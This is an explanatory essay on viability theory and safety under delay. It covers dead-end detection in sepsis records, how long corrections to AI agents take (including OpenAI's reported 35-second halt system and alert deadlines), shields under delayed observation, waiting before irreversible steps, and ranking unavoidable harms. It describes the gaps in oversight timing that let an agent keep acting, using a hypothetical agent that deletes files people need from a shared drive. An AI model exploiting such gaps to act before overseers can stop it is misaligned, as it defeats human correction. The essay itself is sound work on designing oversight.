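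Their method scores a treatment a in a state s by a number Q(s, a) between −1 and 0, where −Q is the probability that the patient dies even with the best possible care afterwards. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q is −1 for every treatment. The researchers propose that doctors choose a treatment with probability no greater than 1 + Q, so a treatment with at least an 80 per cent risk of death is chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. This rule can help keep patients out of dead-ends, but it can't guide treatment inside one, because the limit there is zero for every treatment and the probabilities have to add up to one.

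The records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. They contained 44 measurements in four-hour steps, and the possible actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network estimated the risk of death and another the chance of recovery. The researchers tested both on 2,942 held-back patients, including 282 who died.

The networks' estimates were imperfect, so the researchers raised a red flag before the score reached −1. On the first network, a median score of −0.25 across the treatments was enough. Taken literally, that score means a 25 per cent risk of death, which is far from a dead end.

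The flags separated the two groups. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the method identified 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as being in a dead-end, and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of survivors. But survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one, so if these rates apply to the whole test group, the method picked out about eight patients who died and five who lived. Flags that lasted were more reliable. Among the patients who died, 32.6 per cent stayed on red for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. That is roughly 92 patients who died and 13 who lived. Those 13 cannot have been in a dead-end, since they recovered.

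Fatemi and colleagues compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, around the time of each patient's first flag. The groups' estimated prospects were similar beforehand and diverged afterwards, and the decline began four to eight hours before the flag. The networks also scored the treatments patients received well below the best fifth of those available. The researchers conclude that better options existed and that some dead-ends may be preventable, but they relied on the networks' scores, which they hadn't tested on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review.

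The researchers warn that even a red flag is not an exact dead-end and that nobody should use the method on its own to refuse treatment. The records give a strong reason for this caution, because the researchers count the last entry for a patient who didn't survive as death, even if staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. A network trained on such data may partly learn when people stopped treatment, instead of when treatment could no longer work. If doctors then stopped treatment because of its flags, the flagged patients would die, and the new records would appear to confirm the flags.

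## When a correction arrives too late to work

In the examples so far, the driver braked at the instant of the warning. Real corrections take longer. Someone has to notice that the agent's course is wrong, decide what to do about it and get a message to the agent, and then the new action has to take effect. The correction delay D is the sum of these times, counted from the moment the course goes wrong:

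D = noticing + deciding + transmitting + taking effect

The agent keeps acting throughout.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts output from an OpenAI model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* repeats the figure later that month. The 35 seconds cover sending the decision and putting it into effect. The system refuses the job's next request for model output, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

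A halt of this kind stops the agent's output but not the effects of its earlier actions. If the agent has already sent an email or started a long job on another machine, refusing its next request won't recall the email or stop the job.

Noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than 35 seconds. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. In a September 2026 case described by 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected a problem within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4 per cent of that time, so in a case like this a faster decision would have helped far more than a faster halt. But if an agent can do its damage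 in ten seconds, a 35-second halt is too slow even when the decision is immediate.

### Latent actions and the last useful moment

Latent actions are those that the agent has already issued, or is certain to carry out, before a correction can take effect. The correction can't change them, so its success depends on where they leave the agent. Let x be the state when the correction sets out, and A the list of latent actions. Because other people and events also affect the outcome, A may lead to any of several states. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, call the set of these states the forward set. A correction is in time if

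every state in the forward set of x under A lies in Viab(K),

and the latent actions cause no violation on the way there. If outside events can still interfere afterwards, Viab(K) has to be the robust kernel, from which some strategy works whatever happens. When only some of the states pass, the correction may still work, but nobody can rely on it.

If the agent's present course is predictable, the test becomes a deadline. Let t* be the last time at which the agent, on its present course, is still in the viability kernel. This is the last useful moment: a correction that takes effect at t* can still avoid a violation, and a later one can't. If the course went wrong at time t₀, the correction is in time only if

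t₀ + D ≤ t*.

The last moment when a correction can work comes before the violation, often well before it. A car 100 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second reaches it after 5 seconds. But the car leaves the kernel after 3.75 seconds, when it is 25 metres from the wall, so the brakes have to start working by then.

Suppose that a second passes between the passenger's shout and the braking. The car covers 20 metres in that second, and then needs its usual 25 metres to stop. The safe distance therefore rises to

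vD + v²/2a = 20 + 25 = 45 metres,

where D now counts only the second after the shout. The passenger has to shout within 2.75 seconds. If the shout comes at 30 metres, the driver has 10 metres left when the brakes bite, and the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 10) ≈ 15.5 metres per second.

| Distance at the warning | Braking at once | Braking after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | stops 25 m short | stops 5 m short |
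| 45 m | stops 20 m short | stops at the wall |
| 40 m | stops 15 m short | hits at 8.9 m/s |
| 30 m | stops 5 m short | hits at 15.5 m/s |
| 25 m | stops at the wall | hits at 17.9 m/s |
| 16 m | hits at 12 m/s | hits at 20 m/s, before the brakes bite |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to it. With a one-second delay, a car going slower than 16 metres per second travels further before the brakes engage than after, so an earlier warning helps more than better brakes at those speeds.

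The 45 metres also depend on the car keeping a steady speed during the second of delay. If the car is instead accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 21 metres in that second and reaches 22 metres per second, so it needs about 51 metres in all to stop. If the driver is already braking at half strength, the car needs only 34 metres. Cars with the same position and speed can therefore have different deadlines, because their latent actions differ.

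A slow overseer has an effect similar to momentum, because a software agent keeps acting until it is stopped. Suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds, and its human reviewer needs 3 minutes from first looking at a problem to stopping it. The agent takes 180 / 5 = 36 actions in that time. If the halt itself took another 35 seconds, as it can at OpenAI, the agent would take 43.

An agent clearing out a shared drive might start deleting files that people need. The recycle bin holds 50 files, and the 51st deletion permanently erases the oldest. If the agent deletes another 36 files between the time a reviewer starts looking and the time the agent stops, the reviewer has to start by the fourteenth deletion to save them all. At one deletion every five seconds, that is 65 seconds after the first. No file is permanently erased for another three minutes, so a reviewer who opens the bin after two minutes,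 already too late to save every file, will find them all still there and may reasonably conclude that there is no hurry.

The count of 36 is useful only if the actions are all about the same size. A single command can delete ten thousand files, and one such command among the latent actions matters more than the other 35 combined. An overseer can extend the deadline by reviewing faster, slowing the agent down, or limiting how much one action can do. In the example, if the agent acted every 10 seconds, it could make 32 deletions before the review had to start, instead of 14.

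### Choosing an action from old information

The test above assumes that whoever chooses the corrected action knows where the latent actions have led, but often nobody does, because observations arrive late too. Computer scientists study this problem as a safety game under delayed observation.

In a safety game, the environment and the agent take turns. The environment picks an input, such as another car's move, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. When observations arrive without delay, the pruning method for the viability kernel solves the game with one change. A state now survives a round of pruning only if, for every input, the agent has some action that leads to a surviving state. Engineers can use the result to build a shield, a program between the agent and the world that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

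If observations arrive δ steps late, the shield has to approve an action at step n with nothing newer than the state at step n − δ. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that playing the game under such a delay amounts to choosing each action δ steps in advance. To choose well, the shield needs both the last observed state and a memory of the δ latent actions issued since.

Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2025) illustrate the reason with a small game in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, slightly simplified here. A system is at the left, in the middle or at the right, and its controller chooses action a or b. At the left only a is safe, and at the right only b is safe. In the middle both are safe, but a sends the system to the left and b sends it to the right. After a safe action at either end, the environment sends the system to the middle or to the opposite end.

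The controller can still always win when observations arrive one round late. If it last observed the system at the left, the system is now in the middle or at the right, and b is safe in both places. If it last observed the system at the right, a is safe by the same reasoning. But if it last observed the system in the middle, the system is now at the left or at the right, where opposite actions are safe. The controller can tell which from its own latent action, because a led to the left and b to the right.

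The guarantee fails when observations arrive two rounds late. Suppose the controller last observed the system at the left and has since issued a and then b, the only safe choices. After a, the system was in the middle or at the right. After b, it could be anywhere. All three positions are in the kernel, so the system passes the test for a correction in time. But a is fatal at the right and b is fatal at the left, so no single action is sure to be safe. An overseer who can't see the current state therefore needs a stronger condition: a single action must be safe in every state of the forward set and leave the overseer able to find such an action next time.

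The same need for memory appears in continuous time. In *Viability and Control of a Delayed SIR Epidemic*, Breda, Della Rossa and Freddi (2024) study how to keep an epidemic from overfilling intensive care. In their model, people become infectious only after a period h. A lockdown reduces the rate of transmission at once, but the number of people who can pass on the disease depends on how many had it h days earlier. Today's numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the hospitals will cope, so the state has to be the whole history from h days ago until now, and the researchers define viability for sets of such histories. The delay here is in the disease rather than in observations, but the recent infections play the same role as a queue of latent actions. If there is a limit on how fast the past numbers could have changed, the viable region approaches the ordinary one as h shrinks to zero.

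### Computing how much delay a state can tolerate

The direct way to solve a delayed game is to treat each combination of a state and a queue of latent actions as a new state, and then prune as before. This soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. With three possible actions and a delay of 36 steps, each original state has 3³⁶ possible queues, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

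Cano Córdoba and colleagues use Chen and colleagues' quicker method. It first solves the game with no delay and deletes every state from which the agent can't be sure of winning. It then solves the remaining game with a delay of one step, deletes the newly lost states, and repeats this for two steps and so on. This works because an agent with fresh information can always act as if its information were old. A state that is lost under a short delay is therefore also lost under any longer one, so the method doesn't need to examine it again.

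The method gives each state a controllability value, the longest delay under which the agent can still guarantee safety from there. For the car at a steady speed, the value is the margin, m = d − v²/2a, divided by the speed. At 45 metres it is 20 / 20 = 1 second, and at 30 metres it is 5 / 20 = 0.25 seconds. An overseer who needs one second to intervene can compare that time directly with the controllability value.

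A state's distance from danger is different from the delay it can tolerate. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the robustness of a state as the smallest number of steps from it to an unsafe state. The later *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) includes a game in which a state a fixed number of steps from danger tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. Similarly, someone standing still one step from a cliff edge needs no warning unless they start to walk. Robustness takes much less computation, though, and it did almost as well in the experiments below.

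Chen and colleagues showed that a computer can always determine whether any strategy survives a given delay, although the time it needs may grow exponentially with the delay. Fränzle and colleagues then asked whether a controller can win however long the delay is. For safety games, in which the controller must avoid a danger, they proved that this question is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. If the controller must reach a target instead, the question is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can answer it quickly for every game.

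They also prove that each safety game has a decisive delay, meaning that a controller that can win under that delay can win under any delay. The decisive delay can be exponentially long in the size of the game, so success under a few short delays is weak evidence about longer ones.

A controller that can no longer guarantee success may still succeed. In some delayed games, neither the controller nor the environment has a strategy that is sure to win, and a controller that chooses partly at random can do better than one with a fixed plan. For every fraction between 0 and 1, Fränzle and colleagues construct a game that the best possible controller wins with exactly that probability.

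### What delay costs in practice

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA, after making its standard automated driver more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The shield controlled one car and had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, and each move lasted half a second. The researchers made the model pessimistic by giving its cars stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated cars had.

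With no delay, the shield braked once and kept braking until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and switched on and off several times in a single approach. It had to allow for the worst the other car could have done since the last observation, and then the next observation showed that the car hadn't done it. The shield prevented a collision in every situation the researchers tried.

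In another scenario, pedestrians near a crossing could move a metre in any direction every half second. The shield's list of safe actions was occasionally empty, which the researchers attributed to rounding errors in the grid. No violation followed, so an empty list in a cautious model can be a false alarm.

The other test took place on a grid of squares with four dead ends. A robot collected treasures while a child chased it, partly at random, and the shield had to prevent them from colliding. When there were several safe replacements, one version of the shield chose the action with the best average robustness over the forward set, and the other chose the one with the best average controllability. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

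| Delay in steps | Treasures, robustness shield | Treasures, controllability shield | Interventions, robustness shield | Interventions, controllability shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected about a third fewer treasures, because the shield kept it further from where the child had last been. The researchers had designed the controllability shield to reduce interventions caused by delay. It intervened less often than the other version at delays of up to two steps, but not at three. In most states the two versions chose the same action.

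The shields were slow to compute even for short delays. For the junction, the computation took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 seconds for two and 167 seconds for three. If the time kept growing about 3.5-fold with each step, a delay of 36 steps would take trillions of years. The exact method is therefore impractical for the software agent with the slow reviewer, even if somebody could list the agent's states. A cruder limit still works, such as a cap on deletions based on how many the bin can hold.

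### Acting before the answer comes

The agent can't always speed up its overseer, but it can often choose what to do while it waits. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible act has an extra drawback when useful information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land. Waiting to build lets someone act on a later discovery that the land is worth more untouched, and they can still build if it isn't. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping this choice open quasi-option value.

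Suppose an agent can delete an old archive today or wait until tomorrow, when a reviewer will say whether anybody needs it. Deleting it today saves 20 euros in storage, and deleting it tomorrow saves 10. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody needs the archive, in which case deleting it on either day causes a loss of 70 euros.

If the agent ignores the coming answer, it compares three plans:

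- Delete today: 20 − 0.2 × 70 = 6 euros
- Delete tomorrow: 10 − 0.2 × 70 = −4 euros
- Never delete: 0 euros

Waiting is worth more than deleting the archive today. An agent that waits can find out whether anyone needs the archive and delete it only if nobody does. Nobody needs it 80 per cent of the time, and deleting it then saves 10 euros, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 euros. Without the prospect of an answer, keeping the archive would be worth 0. The difference of 8 euros is the quasi-option value, which the agent loses by deleting today. Once the agent counts this loss, the apparent gain of 6 euros from deleting today becomes a loss of 2.

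The argument favours waiting only when somebody is likely enough to need the archive. Let p be the chance that somebody does. An agent that ignores the answer deletes today whenever 20 − 70p is above zero, which means p is below about 29 per cent. An agent that takes the answer into account deletes today only if 20 − 70p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means p is below about 17 per cent. The two agents therefore act differently only when p is between about 17 and 29 per cent. At 5 per cent, both should delete the archive today.

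The reviewer's answer also has to be reliable. If the reviewer recognises a needed archive only half the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 70) = 2 euros, and deleting today is better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the reviewer recognises more than five in six of the needed archives. The information also has to arrive even if the agent doesn't act. If the only way to learn whether anyone needs the archive is to delete it and see who complains, the agent learns nothing by waiting.

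When feedback is worth waiting for, the correction delay determines how long to wait. Suppose the agent announces an irreversible step at time t and carries it out at t + h. If the step is wrong, the overseer can notice it from time t onwards, and the correction takes effect by t + D. It can stop the step only if

h ≥ D.

An agent should therefore wait at least as long as a correction takes to arrive before taking an irreversible step. The wait has to start when the agent announces the step to the overseer, not when it privately decides to act, because nobody can object to a plan they can't see. The wait should also be long enough for slow corrections, not just typical ones. If nine reviews in ten take 3 minutes and the tenth takes 20, a 3-minute wait is too short for one correction in ten.

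Holding back one step need not delay the agent much, because it can do other work that is easy to reverse in the meantime. A correction would then arrive in time to stop any of its latent actions. But reversible steps can still add up to something irreversible. Each deletion from the shared drive can be reversed only until the bin is full, so the agent has to apply the rule to the total as well as to each step.

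Sometimes waiting is the irreversible step. If a thief is using a stolen password to copy a thousand customer records a minute, an agent that waits three minutes for approval lets the thief copy three thousand, which nobody can undo. Blocking the account for an hour is easy to reverse, so here the same argument favours acting at once.

In harder cases, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. If a surgeon waits for a test result before amputating a leg, the patient may die, but operating immediately may remove a healthy leg. Quasi-option value can settle such a choice only if the surgeon also counts the losses waiting may cause. In the archive example, even a small expected loss from waiting can change the decision. Suppose waiting also brings a 10 per cent chance that the disk fills up overnight and the company loses 30 euros in orders. Waiting is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 euros,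 and the agent does better to delete the archive today, before the reviewer has answered.

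## Choosing the least harmful option when every option does harm

A yes-or-no safety constraint can guide an agent only while some action keeps the agent in the viability kernel. The constraint treats hitting a wall at 12 metres per second the same as hitting it at 20, so an agent that can no longer recover also needs a ranking of violations from mild to severe.

To rank harmful options, an agent has to score the harm in each possible course of events, or path, and combine the scores when it doesn't know which path will follow. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, writes this as F[Ψ(path)]. Ψ scores the harm of one path, for example by the time it spends outside the constraint set K. F is a risk measure that combines the scores, such as their average, the worst score, or the average of the worst few per cent.

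### Time, depth and accumulated harm

The simplest cost is time in violation. Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, define the minimal time of crisis as the least total time that the system must spend outside K from a given starting state. In the notation of Bayen and Rapaport (2017), in *About the Minimal Time Crisis Problem*, it is

θ(x₀) = min over all controls of ∫ 1[x(t) ∉ K] dt,

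where the bracket equals 1 while the state is outside K and 0 while it is inside. For every state in the viability kernel, θ is zero.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre show that finding θ is a viability problem with one extra variable. In outline, the agent gets a budget y of time it may spend outside K. The budget runs down while the state is outside K, stays constant while the state is inside, and must never fall below zero. A state x with budget y is viable exactly when y is at least θ(x), so a pruning algorithm can find both the kernel and the least time in violation. On a grid with a hundred points per dimension, the extra variable means checking a hundred times as many points.

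Spending as little time as possible outside K is different from returning to the kernel as fast as possible. Suppose the website from the earlier example has gone offline. The agent can install automatic clean-up immediately, which keeps the site offline for 60 minutes but solves the problem permanently. Or it can restart the site after 10 minutes. The disk then takes a day to fill up again, and the agent can use that day to prepare, so that the installation takes the site offline for only 20 minutes. The second plan halves the total time offline but leaves the site outside the kernel for a day, during which something else could go wrong.

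Bayen and Rapaport show that θ never exceeds the shortest time needed to reach the kernel, and that the two are equal if every state in K is viable. *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* compares the two goals for a manager who wants to keep the number of prey above a threshold. From many starting states, minimising the time of crisis leaves the prey below the threshold for less time than returning to the kernel as fast as possible. A later version, *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel*, works out the best strategy when the manager controls the predators' death rate.

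If no course of action can end the violations, the time of crisis θ may be infinite. *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model* (Béné, Doyen and Gabay, 2000) uses θ to separate reversible crises in a fishery from irreversible ones, which it links to the extinction of the fish. But θ can't rank the irreversible crises, because it is infinite for any permanent loss, whether small or large.

Depth is another candidate. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe a standard measure from control engineering, here called the safety value:

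V(x) = max over all controls of the minimum over time of r(x(t)).

Here r is the signed distance to the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. If the safety value of an overheating tank is −8, even the best course of action takes it 8 degrees over its limit. For the car, though, the distance to the wall can't fall below zero, so crashes at 4 and at 20 metres per second get the same value unless r also includes speed.

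A violation's depth and its duration each measure only part of the harm. Accumulated harm combines them by adding up the excess over time, for instance in degree-seconds.

### Three options for an overheating tank

Suppose an agent controls a chemical tank that is about to pass its temperature limit. Option A takes the tank 1 degree over for 60 seconds, and option B takes it 8 degrees over for 5 seconds. Option C has a 10 per cent chance of taking it 25 degrees over for 30 seconds, and otherwise keeps it within the limit. No option is certain to keep the tank within its limit.

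| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time over the limit | 60 s | 5 s | 3 s | C |
| Longest possible time over the limit | 60 s | 5 s | 30 s | B |
| Greatest possible excess | 1° | 8° | 25° | A |
| Expected degree-seconds | 60 | 40 | 75 | B |
| Chance of any violation | 100% | 100% | 10% | C |
| Chance of going more than 20° over | 0% | 0% | 10% | A and B |

Changing only the risk measure, as the first two rows do, changes the answer from C to B. Disagreement about the probabilities can also change it. De Lara suggests taking the worst figure that anyone involved believes. If one engineer puts the chance of failure under option C at 10 per cent and another at 30, the expected time for C becomes 9 seconds, and B is better.

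The right measure depends on how the heat does its damage. If it weakens the steel gradually, degree-seconds are a reasonable guide and B is best. If a seal melts at 5 degrees over the limit, A is much better than B. If the contents catch fire at 20 degrees over, A and B may both be harmless, while C carries a one in ten chance of a fire. An agent that knows the limit but not the reason for it can't tell which of these applies.

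Even a technical shortcut can reverse the ranking. The jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of K makes θ awkward to minimise, so Bayen and Rapaport replace it with a smooth weight, 1 − exp(−d²/2ε), where d is the distance from K. They prove that the solutions approach those of the original problem as ε shrinks to zero. But with ε set at 50, the expected scores for A, B and C are about 0.6, 2.4 and 3.0 seconds, which ranks A best and C worst, the reverse of their order by true expected time.

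### Ranking the rules

Combining different kinds of harm into a single score requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others. Designers may be sure that hitting a pedestrian is worse than crossing a solid line without knowing how many times worse. Minimum-violation planning, which Tumova and colleagues developed in *Least-Violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (2013), uses priorities instead. For each rule, the planner measures how much of a trajectory would have to be removed for the rest to obey it. It then compares trajectories on the most important rules first and uses less important ones to break ties. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, the car crosses the solid line, but for as short a time as possible.

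Censi and colleagues generalise the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority ranking that may be incomplete, and each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, the other breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly. When the designers haven't ranked two rules against each other, the rulebook may leave several trajectories that neither beat one another nor tie, and the car still has to pick one.

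For the tank, the top rule might be to stay less than 20 degrees over the limit, and the next to spend as little time over it as possible. Option C does worst on the top rule, and B then beats A because it spends less time over the limit. But a strict ranking can give tiny differences too much weight. If B had a one in a billion chance of going 20 degrees over, the agent would have to choose A, however much worse A was on every other rule. Designers can tell the agent to ignore differences that small, but many of them in a row can add up to a large one.

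A simpler rule in robotics is that if a collision has to happen, the robot should be at rest when it does. Macek, Fraichard and colleagues called this passive motion safety in 2009. It replaces the requirement to avoid every collision with a weaker one, which a robot may be able to meet when it can't guarantee the original. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi showed in 2012 that even a robot with a limited field of view can guarantee passive motion safety.

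If a robot travelling at 20 metres per second stops before a head-on collision with a cyclist travelling at 5, the collision speed falls from 25 metres per second to 5. But the cyclist still has to avoid the robot. Passive friendly safety therefore requires the robot not only to stop before any collision but also to leave others enough time to stop or steer around it. Neither requirement helps a car waiting at a traffic light with a distracted truck driver behind it, because the car has already stopped.

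### Reducing the severity of a crash

Road accidents are one area where researchers have data on how severity relates to harm. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, use a formula based on German records of 2,127 pedestrians. A pedestrian whom a car hits at v kilometres per hour dies with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)).

If a pedestrian were standing in place of the wall, the driver who brakes 16 metres away would hit them at 43 kilometres per hour, with about a 5 per cent risk of death. Without braking, the speed would be 72 kilometres per hour and the risk about 40 per cent. Braking therefore cuts the risk of death to about an eighth of what it would have been, but the impact energy only to 36 per cent. Measuring the benefit of a late correction by impact energy would understate it here.

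Porav and Newman trained two programs in the driving simulator CARLA to steer and brake when a collision was imminent. One received the same penalty for each person in a collision, whatever the speed. The other received a penalty equal to the estimated probability of death or severe injury. The researchers compared both with a car that could only brake in a straight line. With half a second left before impact, the risk of severe injury to pedestrians was as follows:

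| Speed | Straight braking | Fixed penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.89% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| 20 m/s | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
| 30 m/s | 6.08% | 2.86% | 3.49% |

The graded penalty worked better at the two lower speeds but worse at 30 metres per second, where it also did worse for people in cars. This is a little surprising, because the researchers scored both programs with the same injury formulas they used to train the graded one. The fixed penalty alone produced much of the improvement over straight braking, presumably because avoiding a collision prevents more injury than softening it. In the simulation, other road users did nothing to avoid the crash.

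Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of a car approaching a junction blocked by a truck. Compared with emergency braking alone, evasive steering avoided 81 per cent of the collisions and reduced the mean impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 kilometres per hour. Only 1.9 per cent of the feasible combinations of speed, time and road friction fell in an intermediate band where the car had to settle for a milder crash. At that junction, giving the car the option to steer mattered much more than ranking the crashes it couldn't avoid.

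The ranking can still determine whether the car uses the new action. In *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions*, Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues (2024) would accept a higher risk of property damage in return for a lower risk of death. They reserve aggressive manoeuvres for preventing irreversible losses that ordinary manoeuvres can't prevent. The 2026 paper's general definition counts property damage as irreversible, but its junction example lists damage to the vehicle as reversible. A car might therefore swerve violently to protect its bumper if it followed the general definition, but not if it followed the example.

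### Penalties and discounting

Many learning systems have no separate constraint. The designer gives the agent rewards for its task and a penalty p for failure, and hopes that p is large enough. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is always a finite penalty that is large enough. With such a penalty, an agent that starts in the viability kernel stays there and does its task as well as it can without failing. A larger penalty also works in theory, but it can make learning harder in practice.

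Their main condition is that an agent outside the kernel can put off failure for at most some time T. If the agent discounts rewards at time t by a factor e^(−t/τ), a sufficient penalty is anything above

p* = (Rτ − V₀)·e^(T/τ) − Rτ,

where R is the highest rate of reward outside the kernel and V₀ is the lowest value that a safe agent can expect from inside it. The exponential term is there because an agent that can put off failure also puts off the penalty, which then counts for less.

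Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. Under a badly chosen reward, the robot loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains one point per unit of time while it falls off the edge. With τ = 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, the penalty for hitting the floor has to be above 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, above 295 if it takes five, and above about 43,900 if it takes ten.

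Better rewards can make a large penalty unnecessary. In a satellite simulation, any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned a reward only for settling at its target. When it also earned rewards for passing near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward, because a satellite on its way to failure could still collect some of the rewards.

Penalties work less well when the designer wants to allow a small amount of risk. In another of the paper's examples, the agent should take a risky action one time in ten. It always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it has no preference, so no penalty reliably produces the behaviour the designer wants. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with agents that earn a bonus for keeping their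 choices varied. No finite penalty makes these agents obey the constraint exactly, because they always have some chance of choosing each action. Above a finite threshold, though, such an agent's most likely action is one that the constrained agent would also favour.

These results are about keeping an agent in the kernel. Once it has left, a large fixed penalty mainly gives it a reason to delay failure. For the car approaching the wall, full braking both delays and softens the crash. But a driver who can't stop in time might have to choose between a nearby hedge and a wall further on. If both crashes carry the same penalty, an agent that discounts the future would steer past the hedge and hit the wall.

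Grading the penalty by severity doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step and has to choose between a failure of severity 100 at step 100 and one of severity 50 at step 10. The discounted costs are

100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6 and 50 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 45.2,

so the agent chooses the later failure, which is twice as bad. At this rate, it will accept double the harm in return for any delay of 69 steps or more.

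Béné and colleagues describe the same effect in fishing economics. Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if fish multiply more slowly than the discount rate, the "optimal" policy can be to catch them all and invest the money elsewhere. Viability constraints avoid this because they give every period equal weight.

Delay is sometimes valuable. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody will arrive and prevent the failure, the probability that nobody has come by step 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, and the agent is right to choose the later failure. But designers often choose a discount factor to make learning easier, and such a factor doesn't reflect the chance that help will come. An agent past recovery should discount a failure only by the chance that it won't happen, and count any time to prepare as a separate benefit.

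### Duties that apply after a violation

All these measures describe how bad a violation is, but not whether an agent that has to break one rule still has duties about how it does so. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they are surprisingly hard to express in logic. His example has four statements:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
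- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

These statements sound normal in ordinary language. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it happens in every ideal situation. In every ideal situation Jones goes, and he also tells his neighbours, so he ought to tell them. But the last two statements imply that he ought not to. The logic sorts situations only into ideal and not ideal, so it has the same gap as a yes-or-no safety constraint.

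James Forrester's 1984 gentle murder paradox arises from a single bad act. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does kill Jones, so he ought to kill him gently. Killing someone gently entails killing them, and in standard deontic logic anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it entails. Smith therefore ought to kill Jones. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied in 1985 that the duty concerns only the manner of the killing. Similarly, an instruction to keep any overheating brief doesn't oblige anyone to overheat the tank.

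A common solution is to make obligations conditional. In Bengt Hansson's 1969 system, "Y is obligatory given X" means that Y holds in the best situations where X holds. Given that Jones isn't going, he should stay silent, because misleading his neighbours would make things worse. This works only if someone has ranked the situations where Jones stays home, which again requires a second ordering.

Patricia Greenspan argued in 1975 that a conditional duty becomes an actual one only when the agent can no longer change the condition. While Jones can still reach his neighbours in time, he should go and tell them he is coming. In viability theory's terms, the duty to break a rule as mildly as possible begins when the agent leaves the kernel. Smith can refrain from killing Jones until the moment he does it, so until then he cannot justify the killing by planning to do it gently.

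This is harder to apply when someone can avoid a violation but predictably won't. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never finish the review if he accepted. They argue that he should decline, while their opponents hold that he should accept and write the review. Whichever view is right, an overseer should plan for failure if an agent usually bungles a difficult recovery.

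### Who caused the dilemma

People can face a choice between two wrongs through no fault of their own or through their own fault, for instance by making two promises that they can't both keep. Alan Donagan, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, held that a sound moral system could allow such dilemmas only when the person is at fault. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that even consistent rules can conflict through bad luck, and that people therefore have a further duty to arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts. An agent that keeps itself in the viability kernel does much the same.

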